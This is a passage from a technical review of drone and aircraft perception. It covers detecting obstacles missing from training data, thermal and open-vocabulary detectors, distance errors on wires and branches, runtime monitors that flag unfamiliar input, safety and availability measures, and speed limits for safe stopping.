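In 2021 and 2022, two teams tried to make aircraft software respond to objects outside its training data. Muthali, Laine and Tomlin (2021), in *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms*, tested their method on an autonomous Cessna Grand Caravan developed by Boeing. They trained a network on pictures of ground vehicles on runways and withheld every picture that contained another aircraft. The Cessna still detected an aircraft that came into view and followed it down the runway, with the software running more than five times a second.

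The network classified each pixel as occupied or empty, without naming objects, and estimated how certain each classification was. A pixel with a 45% probability of being occupied counted as empty, but with an uncertainty of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tracking software gave it little weight. An uncertain gap in one frame was therefore less likely to make the software lose an object it was already following.

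The demonstration is encouraging, but it took place on the ground, and the published evidence is a video of one success, with no miss rate. An aircraft on an open runway is also much easier to separate from its background than a cable in front of trees.

Muthali and colleagues also tested a slower version of the method on street scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, using a detector they had trained without pictures of pedestrians or cyclists. In scenes that included pedestrians or cyclists, the method raised the standard tracking score by 27%. But most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms and fewer mix-ups between objects. The share of objects missed fell only from 86.4% to 85.5%.

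Blei and colleagues trained their detector to give unfamiliar objects middling scores. Their software treats a prediction below a lower threshold as background, one above an upper threshold as a known object, and anything in between as unfamiliar. An ordinary network tends to be overconfident, so its scores for known and unfamiliar objects overlap. To separate them, the team added a penalty during training:

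penalty = max(*m* + *H*(known) − *H*(unfamiliar), 0)

Here *H* is the average entropy of the class scores, which is high when the scores are spread over many classes and low when one class has most of the total. The margin *m* sets how far apart the two averages should be. With four classes, equal scores of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. If *m* is 1 and the network gives equal scores to unfamiliar objects and scores like the second set to known ones, the penalty is zero. If the average entropy is the same for both, the penalty is 1.

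Blei and colleagues used computer renderings of 3D models as the unfamiliar objects in their tests. They do not identify the models, so balloons may not have been among them. They trained the detector on 10,071 real images from an Amazon dataset of airborne objects and 692 renderings of five models, then tested it on 3,998 known objects and 332 renderings of three other models. The baseline was the same detector, YoloX, with ordinary training.

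The new training raised a combined score for separating unfamiliar objects from known objects and background by 129%. Accuracy on known objects also improved slightly, from 0.375 to 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the detector ran as fast as before. But for every 100 unfamiliar objects it flagged correctly, the detector still mixed up unfamiliar and known objects about 80 times, and unfamiliar objects and background about 132 times. The network may also have learned partly to recognise renderings, since there were only eight models in total and all of them were rendered.

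Montoya and colleagues have since run a much larger test, with 7,767 real photographs. They trained several detectors on either 20 everyday classes or a set of driving scenes, and added methods that flag a box as unfamiliar. The software found and flagged about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled a known class, such as a fox for a detector trained to recognize dogs. It flagged 3 to 9% of the least similar objects, depending on the method. The detectors drew no box around most of the others, and the methods can only flag objects that have a box. The team also examined an older test set, where one detector trained on driving scenes returned nothing for 59% of the pictures.

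The similar objects were easier to find but more likely to get a wrong label. By analogy, an aircraft detector might well label an oddly shaped balloon as a balloon, which is usually harmless, but miss a crane completely. The images were everyday photographs, so the percentages don't apply directly to a drone's camera.

### Open-vocabulary detectors in aerial images

An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects whose names the user types in, rather than for a fixed list of classes. It has learned from large collections of pictures and text, so in principle an engineer could add "crane" or "clothesline" without retraining it.

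*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five such models on 3,592 drone and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. None of the models had extra training on aerial images. The best, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects and produced 2.2 false boxes for each correct one. It processed 8.5 images a second, so a drone at 15 m/s would fly almost 2 m between results. The two fastest models ran at more than 50 images a second but found only 1.5% and 2.0% of the objects.

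When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO all 80 category names at once, it found 218 objects, but when he entered only the names of categories present in each image, one at a time, it found 3,409. He concludes that confusion between similar categories is the main problem. That explains the improvement, but the model still missed 96% of the objects when given the right names, so most of the misses must have another cause. One likely cause is that the models learned from pictures taken at ground level, in which a car has visible wheels. Adding "Aerial view of" to the names made the model's boxes more reliable, but it found fewer objects.

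These images were taken from above, many of the objects are tiny, and some categories differ only in details such as whether a chimney is smoking. A forward-facing camera on a low-flying drone takes pictures more like the models' training images, so the models may do better on them, but there is little reason to assume so without a test. An open-vocabulary detector also depends on someone thinking of the right name. Tsourveloudis did not test a general prompt such as "obstacle", which would be more useful for avoidance than 80 specific names.

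### From colour to thermal images

Large collections of labelled thermal images are scarce, so engineers often start with a detector trained on colour images. In *Visual Modality Prompt for Adapting Vision-Language Object Detectors*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2024) measured how well two open-vocabulary detectors handle infrared images before and after further training. The scores run from 0 to 100, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true outline enough.

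| Detector | Infrared images | Colour training only | After infrared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | Surveillance camera, pedestrians | 81.0 | 97.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Surveillance camera, pedestrians | 85.5 | 97.2 |
| YOLO-World | Car camera, people and vehicles | 64.7 | 80.5 |
| Grounding DINO | Car camera, people and vehicles | 64.3 | 80.7 |

The colour-trained detectors were still useful, but they scored 12 to 16 points lower than the versions with infrared training. People and cars have distinctive shapes that look much the same in colour and infrared images. Scores would probably drop more for objects that a detector recognises mainly by colour or texture.

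After the extra training on infrared pedestrians, YOLO-World's score on a standard set of colour photographs with 80 classes fell from 51.9 to 0.1. A drone maker could keep the original version for the colour camera, but the thermal version would probably detect pedestrians and little else. It would have lost the ability to recognise many kinds of object, which is what makes an open-vocabulary detector attractive for unfamiliar objects.

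Medeiros and colleagues avoided this loss by leaving the detector unchanged and training a small network to alter each infrared image before it reached the detector. On the surveillance images, this raised YOLO-World's score to 92.8 and kept its score on colour photographs at 51.9. On the car images, it raised YOLO-World's score by about 4 points and Grounding DINO's by less than 1.

In *Thermal-Det*, Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data instead, converting more than a million labelled colour images into artificial thermal ones. They also used pairs of real colour and thermal images, with a colour detector supplying the labels. On three public thermal test sets, their detector beat the best colour-trained competitor by 1.3 to 2.9 points out of 100. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the paper's tables give different scores for the same competitor on the same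 test set, in one case 20.0 and 33.7.

The results for each class are more useful to a drone designer. On one of the harder test sets, the detector scored 36.6 for people but only 0.6 for motorcycles and traffic lights. Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute the low scores to small size and weak thermal contrast, and found a similar pattern in a detector trained on labelled thermal images. Wires and branches are also small and often have little contrast. Converted colour images are unlikely to help with contrast, because a colour photograph does not record how warm a pole was or what its surface reflected.

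General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also have trouble with thermal images. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested 25 of them on about 55,000 questions and found that they consistently failed to reason about temperature. They did worse when the colours used to display the temperatures changed, and further training helped only slightly. These results are a good reason not to let such a model decide from a thermal image whether a flight path is clear, although the test did not measure obstacle detection.

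All the thermal test sets described here consist of images taken from the ground, mostly of street scenes. They show that accuracy drops between colour and thermal images, but a drone maker would have to measure the size of the drop on aerial images.

### Wires, branches and learned distance

A drone must estimate a wire's distance as well as recognise it, because the planner needs both. Software that estimates distance from a single picture can be quite accurate on average and still fail on wires.

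Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk made this failure measurable with *DDOS*, a dataset published in 2024. They simulated 340 drone flights of 10 seconds each in a small town and a park, in weather from sunshine to snowstorms. The resulting 34,000 images come with the exact distance of every pixel up to 100 m and labels for ten classes, including one for wires and cables and others for poles, fences and transmission towers. Such data would be hard to collect on real flights, because measuring the distance to every pixel of a wire outdoors is very difficult and flying close to one is risky.

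They tested three distance-estimating networks and calculated the error for each class as the average of |*d* − *d̂*| / *d*, where *d* is the true distance and *d̂* the estimate. The last column shows the equivalent error for an object 20 m away.

| Class | Relative error | Error at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Wires and cables | 0.95–1.04 | 19–21 m |
| Trees | 0.21–0.38 | 4–8 m |
| Poles and signs | 0.22–0.32 | 4–6 m |
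| Buildings | 0.12–0.20 | 2–4 m |
| Fences and nets | 0.12–0.18 | 2–4 m |

An error of about 1 means that the estimate is off by about the object's full distance. For example, a network would make this error if it estimated that a wire 20 m away was as far as a house 40 m away. The drone would then plan to stop well beyond the wire.

The usual overall score barely reflects errors on wires because wires fill so few pixels. If they make up 0.1% of an image, an error of 1.0 on every wire pixel adds only 0.001 to the average. The best of the three networks had an overall error of 0.136, and a buyer could not tell from that figure alone that the network could not place wires. Buyers should ask for the error on thin objects separately.

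A stereo pair measures distance rather than estimating it from a single image, but thin objects remain difficult. Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues flew a drone with a stereo camera through Finnish forests (*Autonomous Drone Navigation in Forest Environments Using Deep Learning*, 2025). One network compressed each distance image from 129,600 pixels to 128 numbers, and another used those numbers to predict the risk of collision for 256 possible movements, 30 times a second. Because such strong compression can easily lose a branch, the team gave extra weight to errors on branches during training.

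In 180 simulated flights through forests, the new system succeeded 167 times, compared with 156 for the group's earlier system in the same forests. An older version of the planner, without the extra weight on branches, never succeeded. In the densest forest, the new system completed 19 of 20 flights at 1 m/s but only 13 at 2 m/s.

In real forests, the drone completed all five flights among mixed trees but only two of four among dense spruces. It hit trunks in the other two, which Del Col and colleagues attribute to errors in its position estimate and too little time to react. They report that it also often failed to detect thin branches because the stereo measurements were sparse and noisy, though they did not blame thin branches for either crash. The network could compensate for some missing detail, but the quality of the measurements still limited its performance.

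### Comparing the remedies

More varied training data has the strongest evidence, at least for the objects included in that data. The gain of 12 to 16 points on infrared images is large and appeared with two detectors and two test sets. But the objects were people and vehicles, for which labelled infrared datasets already existed. A drone maker can add cranes, scaffolding and advertising balloons, but the training data will still leave out other unfamiliar objects. Engineers also need to retest the old classes after each addition, because new training can make the detector worse at recognizing them.

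Rare or dangerous obstacles are easier to add synthetically, and synthetic obstacles come with exact labels. Their benefit outside simulation is less certain. The forest drone still missed thin branches in real flight, and a million artificial thermal images brought only a small improvement. Synthetic obstacles are therefore useful alongside real recordings, but they are a poor substitute for testing with real objects.

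Muthali and colleagues trained a network to find "any object". This suits obstacle avoidance better than a longer list of classes because the network doesn't need a class name for each obstacle. But it still learns what counts as an object from labelled examples. If a crane appears in the training pictures without a label, the network learns to treat the crane's pixels as empty. The Cessna demonstration shows that the approach can work on one type of object withheld from training, but a miss rate over many types would be much stronger evidence.

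An occupancy map built from measured distances does not depend on training data, and the lidar drone in Bavaria used one to avoid trees. For a low-flying drone, such a map is the best basis for deciding whether to avoid something. It loses this advantage if a trained network estimates the distances. The three networks tested on DDOS would either leave a wire off the map or put it in the wrong place.

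None of these remedies helps detect an object that left no signal. If an image is identical with and without a pane of glass, any software will report an obstacle in both cases or in neither, however it was trained.

A weak signal also limits what training can achieve. Take the 1 cm wire from the thermal camera calculation, which was 1 °C warmer than its background, and suppose the designer accepts a false alarm in 1% of readings. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best possible software would detect the wire in a single pixel this often:

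| Distance | Signal divided by noise | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 m | 5 | 99.6% |
| 50 m | 3 | 75% |
| 100 m | 1.5 | 20% |
| Any, with no contrast | 0 | 1% |

In the last row, the software's detection rate for the wire equals its false alarm rate. Averaging along the wire improves detection in the other rows but not in that one, because it contains no signal.

Software can sometimes infer an invisible object from visible ones. A network may learn that two poles usually have a wire between them and mark the space as occupied, but it would do the same if someone had removed the wire. This inference depends on seeing the poles, so it fails for a single cable whose ends are out of view. So before paying for more training data on an obstacle the drone missed, an engineer should record the same scene with and without the obstacle and check whether the raw sensor data differ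 by more than the noise.

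## Building a monitor that flags unfamiliar input in flight

A runtime monitor can catch some of the obstacles a detector still misses after training. To build one, an engineer has to choose what to monitor, reduce it to a score, set a threshold using held-out recordings of normal flights, combine the results from successive frames, and measure whether the alarms make flights safer.

### Choosing what to monitor

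A monitor can check more than the camera image. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model (for example, its response time) and the model's output. These checks catch different faults. If a thermal camera repeats its last frame while it recalibrates, the frame looks normal, and only a check of the data flow, such as comparing time stamps, reveals the problem.

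According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, names three things to monitor: the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is the network's internal description of the scene. The third matters because an image can look valid and the output can be confident even when the network has not found the features it needs for a reliable answer.

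A monitor can also check whether the detector's outputs agree with one another. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that looks for an object detected in one camera of a stereo pair at the matching place in the other camera's image. If the object is missing there, or disappears between frames, the detector has probably overlooked it. They also describe monitors that learn from past failures, including one that uses a small drone's camera images to predict when the drone will fail to navigate safely. Such a monitor needs examples of failures, so it is likely to be weakest on obstacles unlike any the drone has met before.

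The engineer also has to decide whether to score the whole image or each box. Scoring only the boxes leaves out any object without one. A whole-image score includes an unboxed crane, but if the crane fills only 1% of the picture, it may hardly change the score. Using both is safer, although each adds its own false alarms.

### Six scores and their formulas

In the table, *z* stands for the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities *p*. The features *x* are a list of internal values from one of its last layers.

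| Score | Formula | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*) | Low |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(*zⱼ*) | High |
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)] for the nearest class | High |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from *x* to its *k*-th closest training example | High |
| Disagreement | *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*) | High |
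| Reconstruction error | sum of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)² | High |

Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The energy score uses the size of the raw scores as well as the differences between them. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from a class's average, in standard deviations. To calculate it, the engineer needs each class's average features *μ* and their covariance *C*, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that a class forms one cluster, but the drone has to store training examples and search them in flight.

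Measuring disagreement requires several predictions for the same image. These can come from an ensemble (a set of separately trained networks) or from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. *H* is the entropy, as in the training penalty for unfamiliar objects. If one network gives a balloon a probability of 98% and another gives it 2%, the disagreement is 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59. If both give it 50%, the disagreement is zero, because the predictions are identical even though both are uncertain. The drawback is computing time, since five networks need about five times as much as one.

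Engineers get a reconstruction error from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from them. It learns to rebuild normal images well and may do worse on others. A wire fills so few pixels that leaving it out of the rebuilt image adds little to the total error.

The scores can contradict each other. Suppose a network has only two features and uses them directly as its raw scores for balloon and aircraft. In the training data, balloons average (4, 0) and aircraft average (0, 4). Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. An unfamiliar object produces the features (10, 2).

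| Score | Average balloon (4, 0) | Unfamiliar object (10, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| Energy | −4.02 | −10.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 6.3 |

The network is more confident about the unfamiliar object than about an average balloon, because the gap between its two raw scores is 8 rather than 4. The energy score also misses the object, since it counts large raw scores as a sign of familiarity. The distance score easily flags the object, which is 6.3 from the balloon average, while about 95% of balloons lie within 2.45.

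A distance score fails when the network's features ignore what makes the object unusual. If the object had produced (4, 0), its distance would be zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this a general objection to monitors built on a network that learned only to separate known classes. An uncertainty score, for instance, measures uncertainty about which known label fits, but the engineer wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The objection is sound, but such scores can still be useful because unfamiliar objects often change them. Engineers have to test whether this happens.

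### Setting the threshold

Several measures describe how well a score separates normal frames from unfamiliar ones. Recall is the share of unfamiliar frames that trigger an alarm, the false alarm rate is the share of normal frames that do, and precision is the share of alarms triggered by unfamiliar frames. All three depend on the alarm threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), which is independent of the threshold, is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen normal frame as more normal than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

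To set a threshold, the engineer runs the monitor on normal recordings that weren't used to train the detector or the monitor, and picks a value that most frames pass. Researchers often choose one that 95% of frames pass. At 30 frames a second, the other 5% cause 1.5 false alarms a second, or 900 in a ten-minute delivery.

An operator might accept one false alarm in ten flight hours. At 30 frames per second, that is one false alarm in 1.08 million frames. The 95% threshold flags one normal frame in 20, which is 54,000 times as often.

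A monitor with a good AUC may not work at such a strict threshold, so a supplier's AUC figure is not enough to judge it by. Suppose the scores of normal and unfamiliar frames both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the AUC is 0.95. The monitor then catches 75% of unfamiliar frames at the threshold that passes 95% of normal frames, but only 0.7% at the threshold that allows one false alarm in 1.08 million frames.

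Even a monitor that meets the strict target will mostly raise false alarms if unfamiliar obstacles are rare. Suppose each flight lasts ten minutes, one flight in 1,000 meets such an obstacle, and the monitor catches 90% of these obstacles. In 1,000 flights, or 167 hours, it would raise about 17 false alarms and 0.9 justified ones, a precision of 5%.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) tested an autoencoder that looked for erratic control signals instead of unusual images on more than 5,000 simulated drone flights. Up to 89% of unsafe states came with significant uncertainty in the drone's decisions, up to 74% of uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state, and the warning came up to 50 seconds early. These figures are promising, but the researchers designed the flights to challenge obstacle avoidance. Unsafe states are much rarer on routine deliveries, so far fewer than 74% of the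 alarms would probably be justified there.

### Combining successive frames

Requiring several alarms in a row seems to solve the false alarm problem. If 5% of normal frames exceed the threshold and frames are independent, a run of five happens about once in 30 hours. Waiting for five frames takes 0.17 seconds, during which a drone at 15 m/s flies 2.5 m.

But successive frames are not independent. At 15 m/s, the drone moves only half a metre between frames, so it photographs almost the same scene, in the same light, through the same dirty lens. Low sun that pushes one normal frame over the threshold will probably do the same to the next. Suppose 5% of normal frames exceed the threshold, but each one that does has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Runs of at least five such frames then start about once every 10 seconds instead of once in 30 hours.

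Requiring a longer run would filter out more of these false alarms, but the drone would fly farther before responding. Waiting for 30 frames takes a second, or 15 m of flight, and the hypothetical delivery drone already needs 27 m to stop. It is often better to find out what causes the long runs, such as sun glare, and deal with it separately.

Correlated frames also make a set of recordings less informative than its size suggests. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they divided their data, because those images are so similar that a random split would have leaked information from training into validation. Their 1,458 validation images came from only five runways. If a delivery drone records 100,000 frames on one sunny afternoon, those frames give very little evidence about flying on a wet morning somewhere else.

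One remedy is to calibrate on whole flights. The engineer records the highest score from each of 59 normal ten-minute flights and sets the threshold at the highest of these. If the next flight is comparable to the recorded ones, the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 60, which matches the target of one false alarm in ten hours. This works however strongly the frames within a flight depend on each other, but not if the next flight takes place in a new season or city.

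*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) also calibrates for whole flights. It adapts conformal prediction, which uses past data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The original guarantee covers a single test input, and the paper extends it to a monitor that runs at every step of a flight. The new guarantee ensures that the monitor will catch a perception fault with high probability. It does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

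Some changes are too gradual to detect from a single frame. As a lens becomes scratched, the share of frames above the threshold might rise from 5% to 8% over a month. An operator can detect this by comparing the average across many flights, then inspect the drone on the ground.

### Unusual input and wrong output

A monitor that detects unusual input does not necessarily detect wrong output. The four combinations look like this for a drone:

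| | Detector is right | Detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | It finds an ordinary balloon | It misses an ordinary balloon against a bright cloud |
| Unusual input | It finds a balloon in a new shape | It ignores a crane it never learned |

A perfect detector of unusual input would raise an alarm only for the two cases in the bottom row. It would therefore miss the ordinary balloon and interrupt a flight for the new balloon, which the drone could have avoided without help.

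Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how well detecting unusual input catches the errors of image classifiers. They paired 27 sets of unusual images with each of two networks, for 54 test cases, and simulated a perfect detector by telling it which images were unusual. When the unusual images showed new kinds of object, the median share of network errors it caught was still below 93%. It did worse on blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, and many of its alarms on those images were unnecessary. In one example, a change in brightness lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so the network still classified most of the altered images correctly.

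"Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" recommends judging monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection. The same monitor scores can be used to detect either errors or unusual images, but the monitors rank differently on the two tasks. A monitor that used boxes drawn around the training features had the highest recall for errors, but not for unusual images. The experiments used small images from public classification datasets, so the ranking may differ on a drone.

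Guérin and colleagues also improved the box monitor slightly by fitting it only to training images that the network classified correctly. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network misclassifies (127 of 50,000 for one network in the study). The change raised the monitor's average recall from 75% to 77%, kept its precision at about 68%, and took almost no extra effort.

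For obstacle avoidance, the engineer should count an error, such as a wrong label, only if it would dangerously change the drone's flight path or braking.

Some unfamiliar objects are harmless. In a quadrotor test described in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered a fast anomaly detector. A slower language model then correctly judged that the drone could still land at its intended spot. The anomaly detector processed 18.8 images a second on a computer suited to drones. A second check by a language model could remove many false alarms if the drone has time to wait for it.

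### The 2022 study of emergency landing

Researchers rarely measure a monitor's effect on the safety of the whole aircraft. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) does so for a drone that must choose a landing spot over a city. A network labels each pixel as road, building, tree and so on. The software then looks for circular areas without roads, cars or buildings, ranks them, and submits the best one to the monitor. If the monitor rejects every spot, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

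The original images were too large to process quickly, taking about a minute each, so the network used reduced versions. The basic monitor went back to the full-resolution image but checked only a small patch around the proposed spot. The team then added two other checks:

- The softmax check rejected a spot if the network was torn between a safe and an unsafe label for any pixel, such as tree and road, with at least 25% probability for each.
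- The dropout check ran the network ten times and used the average probability plus three standard deviations.

The table shows the results on 70 undisturbed images taken from a height of about 50 m. Safety gain is the reduction in danger, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the spot chosen without a monitor.

| Monitor | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected | Safety gain | Extra time per image |
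|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| With softmax check | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 | 2.5 s |
| With dropout check | 81.6% | 10.7% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| With both | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 | 36.4 s |

The monitor with the highest recall did not produce the largest safety gain, because it also rejected more safe spots and left the drone with worse spots to choose from. Dropout added more than half a minute with almost no benefit. Guerin and colleagues suspect that this network had too few dropout layers for the method to work, so it may still work on other networks.

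The full-resolution check probably worked best because it gave the network new information, while the other two only reanalysed the network's own answers. But in artificial fog, the check rejected only 65.7% of unsafe spots. With motion blur, it rejected half of the safe spots, and the safety gain fell to 0.026.

### Measuring safety and availability

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turned this approach into three general measures. Let *S* be the expected safety of everything that follows a prediction, and *M* the expected progress of the mission:

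safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

residual hazard = *S*(with perfect perception) − *S*(with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each averaged over the situations in the operating domain. The first two add up to the total hazard caused by the detector's errors, so together they show how much of that hazard the monitor removed. Availability cost measures how much useful flying the operator gave up.

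If every image counts separately and every error is equally dangerous, each measure is a number of images divided by the total. Suppose the detector gets 20 of 100 images wrong. A monitor that rejects 12 of those 20, along with 8 that the detector got right, has a safety gain of 0.12, a residual hazard of 0.08 and an availability cost of 0.08.

These counts can be very misleading. The team ran 53 simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian, with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare, and scored the same monitor both ways.

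| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor did very well when scored frame by frame, but in the simulated drives it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame greatly reduced driving time. The 80% loss is partly a result of the simulation's rules, since a car that could resume driving would lose less. A drone that lands after one false alarm would lose flight time in a similar way.

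The landing monitor's safety gain also fell, from 0.805 when the team scored each proposed spot to 0.108 when they scored the final choice. Counting rejected spots doesn't account for how rejecting a good one can force the drone into a more dangerous landing.

### The 2026 test on runway images

Dario and colleagues used the counting version of these measures to compare three kinds of monitor on their runway detector. The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the planned approach. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model monitor compared the detector's raw scores with its scores for correct detections during training.

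The test set for the monitors had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The detector made an error in 20.2% of them, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to fit the runway. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows how often the detector was wrong on images the monitors accepted.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
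|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half. The team concludes that they complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But the reduction came largely from rejecting 41% of all images, including 39% of those the detector had handled correctly. Rejecting the same number at random would have left the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%. The monitors lowered it only to 17.7%, so the detector's results on accepted images were only slightly more reliable than its results without monitoring.

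The model monitor did best by this measure. About 38% of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 22% for each of the other two. It is also the only one that uses the detector's own response. The operating-domain monitor may still be worthwhile, because an aircraft outside its planned approach has a problem even if the detector finds the runway. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

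The team then added five kinds of disturbance, such as fog and blur, at three strengths. The input monitor rejected every image with medium defocus blur, so residual hazard and availability both fell to zero. With medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. The model monitor caught only 6% of the errors under strong random noise. An average over all 15 combinations would hide these differences. None of the disturbances involved an unfamiliar object.

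### What a monitor can learn from normal data

Engineers usually have plenty of normal data and very little of the unfamiliar data a monitor must detect. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated when a monitor can learn to detect unfamiliar data from normal examples. They call the task learnable if some method, given enough normal examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error for any unfamiliar data within the set of possibilities considered.

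Without any restriction on those possibilities, the task is not learnable. A major reason is overlap, where the same input can be normal or unfamiliar. A sensor miss creates this overlap. For the garden behind clean glass, every score in the table of formulas can be the same with and without the pane, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Ruling out overlap is not enough for many kinds of model. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected neural networks, the task is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the proof gives no guarantee for a realistic number of training flights. The researchers also find favourable cases, such as unfamiliar images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect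 one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such results are too pessimistic, partly because the usual definition of learnability requires a fixed number of examples to be enough for every case. They compare this requirement, which they call uniform learning, with non-uniform learning, in which harder cases may need more examples.

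| What the engineer can assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of more than *τ* between normal and unfamiliar inputs | Possible | Possible if normal inputs span a limited range |
| No overlap, and either kind of input has a smooth distribution | Possible | Possible if normal inputs span a limited range |
| No overlap, and normal inputs fill a convex region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible |
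| The same, with a continuous distribution of normal inputs | Possible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that no method works in every case that fits the assumption, although one may work in a particular case. The first row strengthens the earlier negative results. The second row is the most useful to an engineer. If a gap of *τ* exists, a monitor can safely accept any input within *τ* of a training example and reject everything else. The proof therefore supports a method engineers already use, which is to set a threshold on nearest-neighbour distance.

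It is hard to detect that an image shows something missing from the training data. A wire against the sky changes only a few pixels, while a passing cloud changes thousands. Compared pixel by pixel, an image with the wire may therefore differ less from a training image than two harmless images of the sky differ from each other. A network's features may distinguish the wire more clearly, but there is no guarantee of this for an object the network has never learned.

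Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may perform well partly because the usual test sets have convenient properties, such as a clear gap. Other evidence supports this. In *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), every score tested could separate everyday photographs from a popular set of nature photographs, but the scores were inconsistent on other kinds of unusual image. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most research concentrates on new kinds of object, so published results may be of little use for predicting how a method handles fog or a failing camera.

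A drone maker can get more relevant evidence by leaving whole categories of objects, such as cranes or balloons, out of training and testing the monitor on them. It should report recall separately for each category, because a monitor that flags 95% of withheld balloons may flag hardly any withheld wires. It should also report the object's size in the image and the false alarms per flight hour at the same threshold.

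## Choosing what the drone does when its perception cannot be trusted

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, a drone can slow down, hover, climb, fly back the way it came, land, or stop its motors and open a parachute. Any of these can cause a crash if done in the wrong place. The drone's speed at the time of the alarm determines which are still possible, so a designer has to set the speed limit before choosing among them.

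### How fast the drone can safely fly

A drone covers some distance before it reacts and more while it brakes:

stopping distance = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. For the hypothetical delivery drone at 15 m/s, the 27 m given earlier consists of 4.5 m before it reacts (*t* = 0.3 seconds) and 22.5 m while it brakes (*a* = 5 m/s²). Solving the formula for *v* gives the highest speed from which the drone can stop within a distance *D*:

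*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*

If the drone first detects an obstacle at 20 m, its speed limit is about 12.7 m/s. The last column of the table adds half a second to the delay for a monitor that waits for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm.

| Distance available | Speed limit with 0.3 s delay | Speed limit with 0.8 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4.2 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 6 m | 6.4 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
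| 10 m | 8.6 m/s | 6.8 m/s |
| 20 m | 12.7 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| 27 m | 15.0 m/s | 12.9 m/s |
| 70 m | 25.0 m/s | 22.8 m/s |

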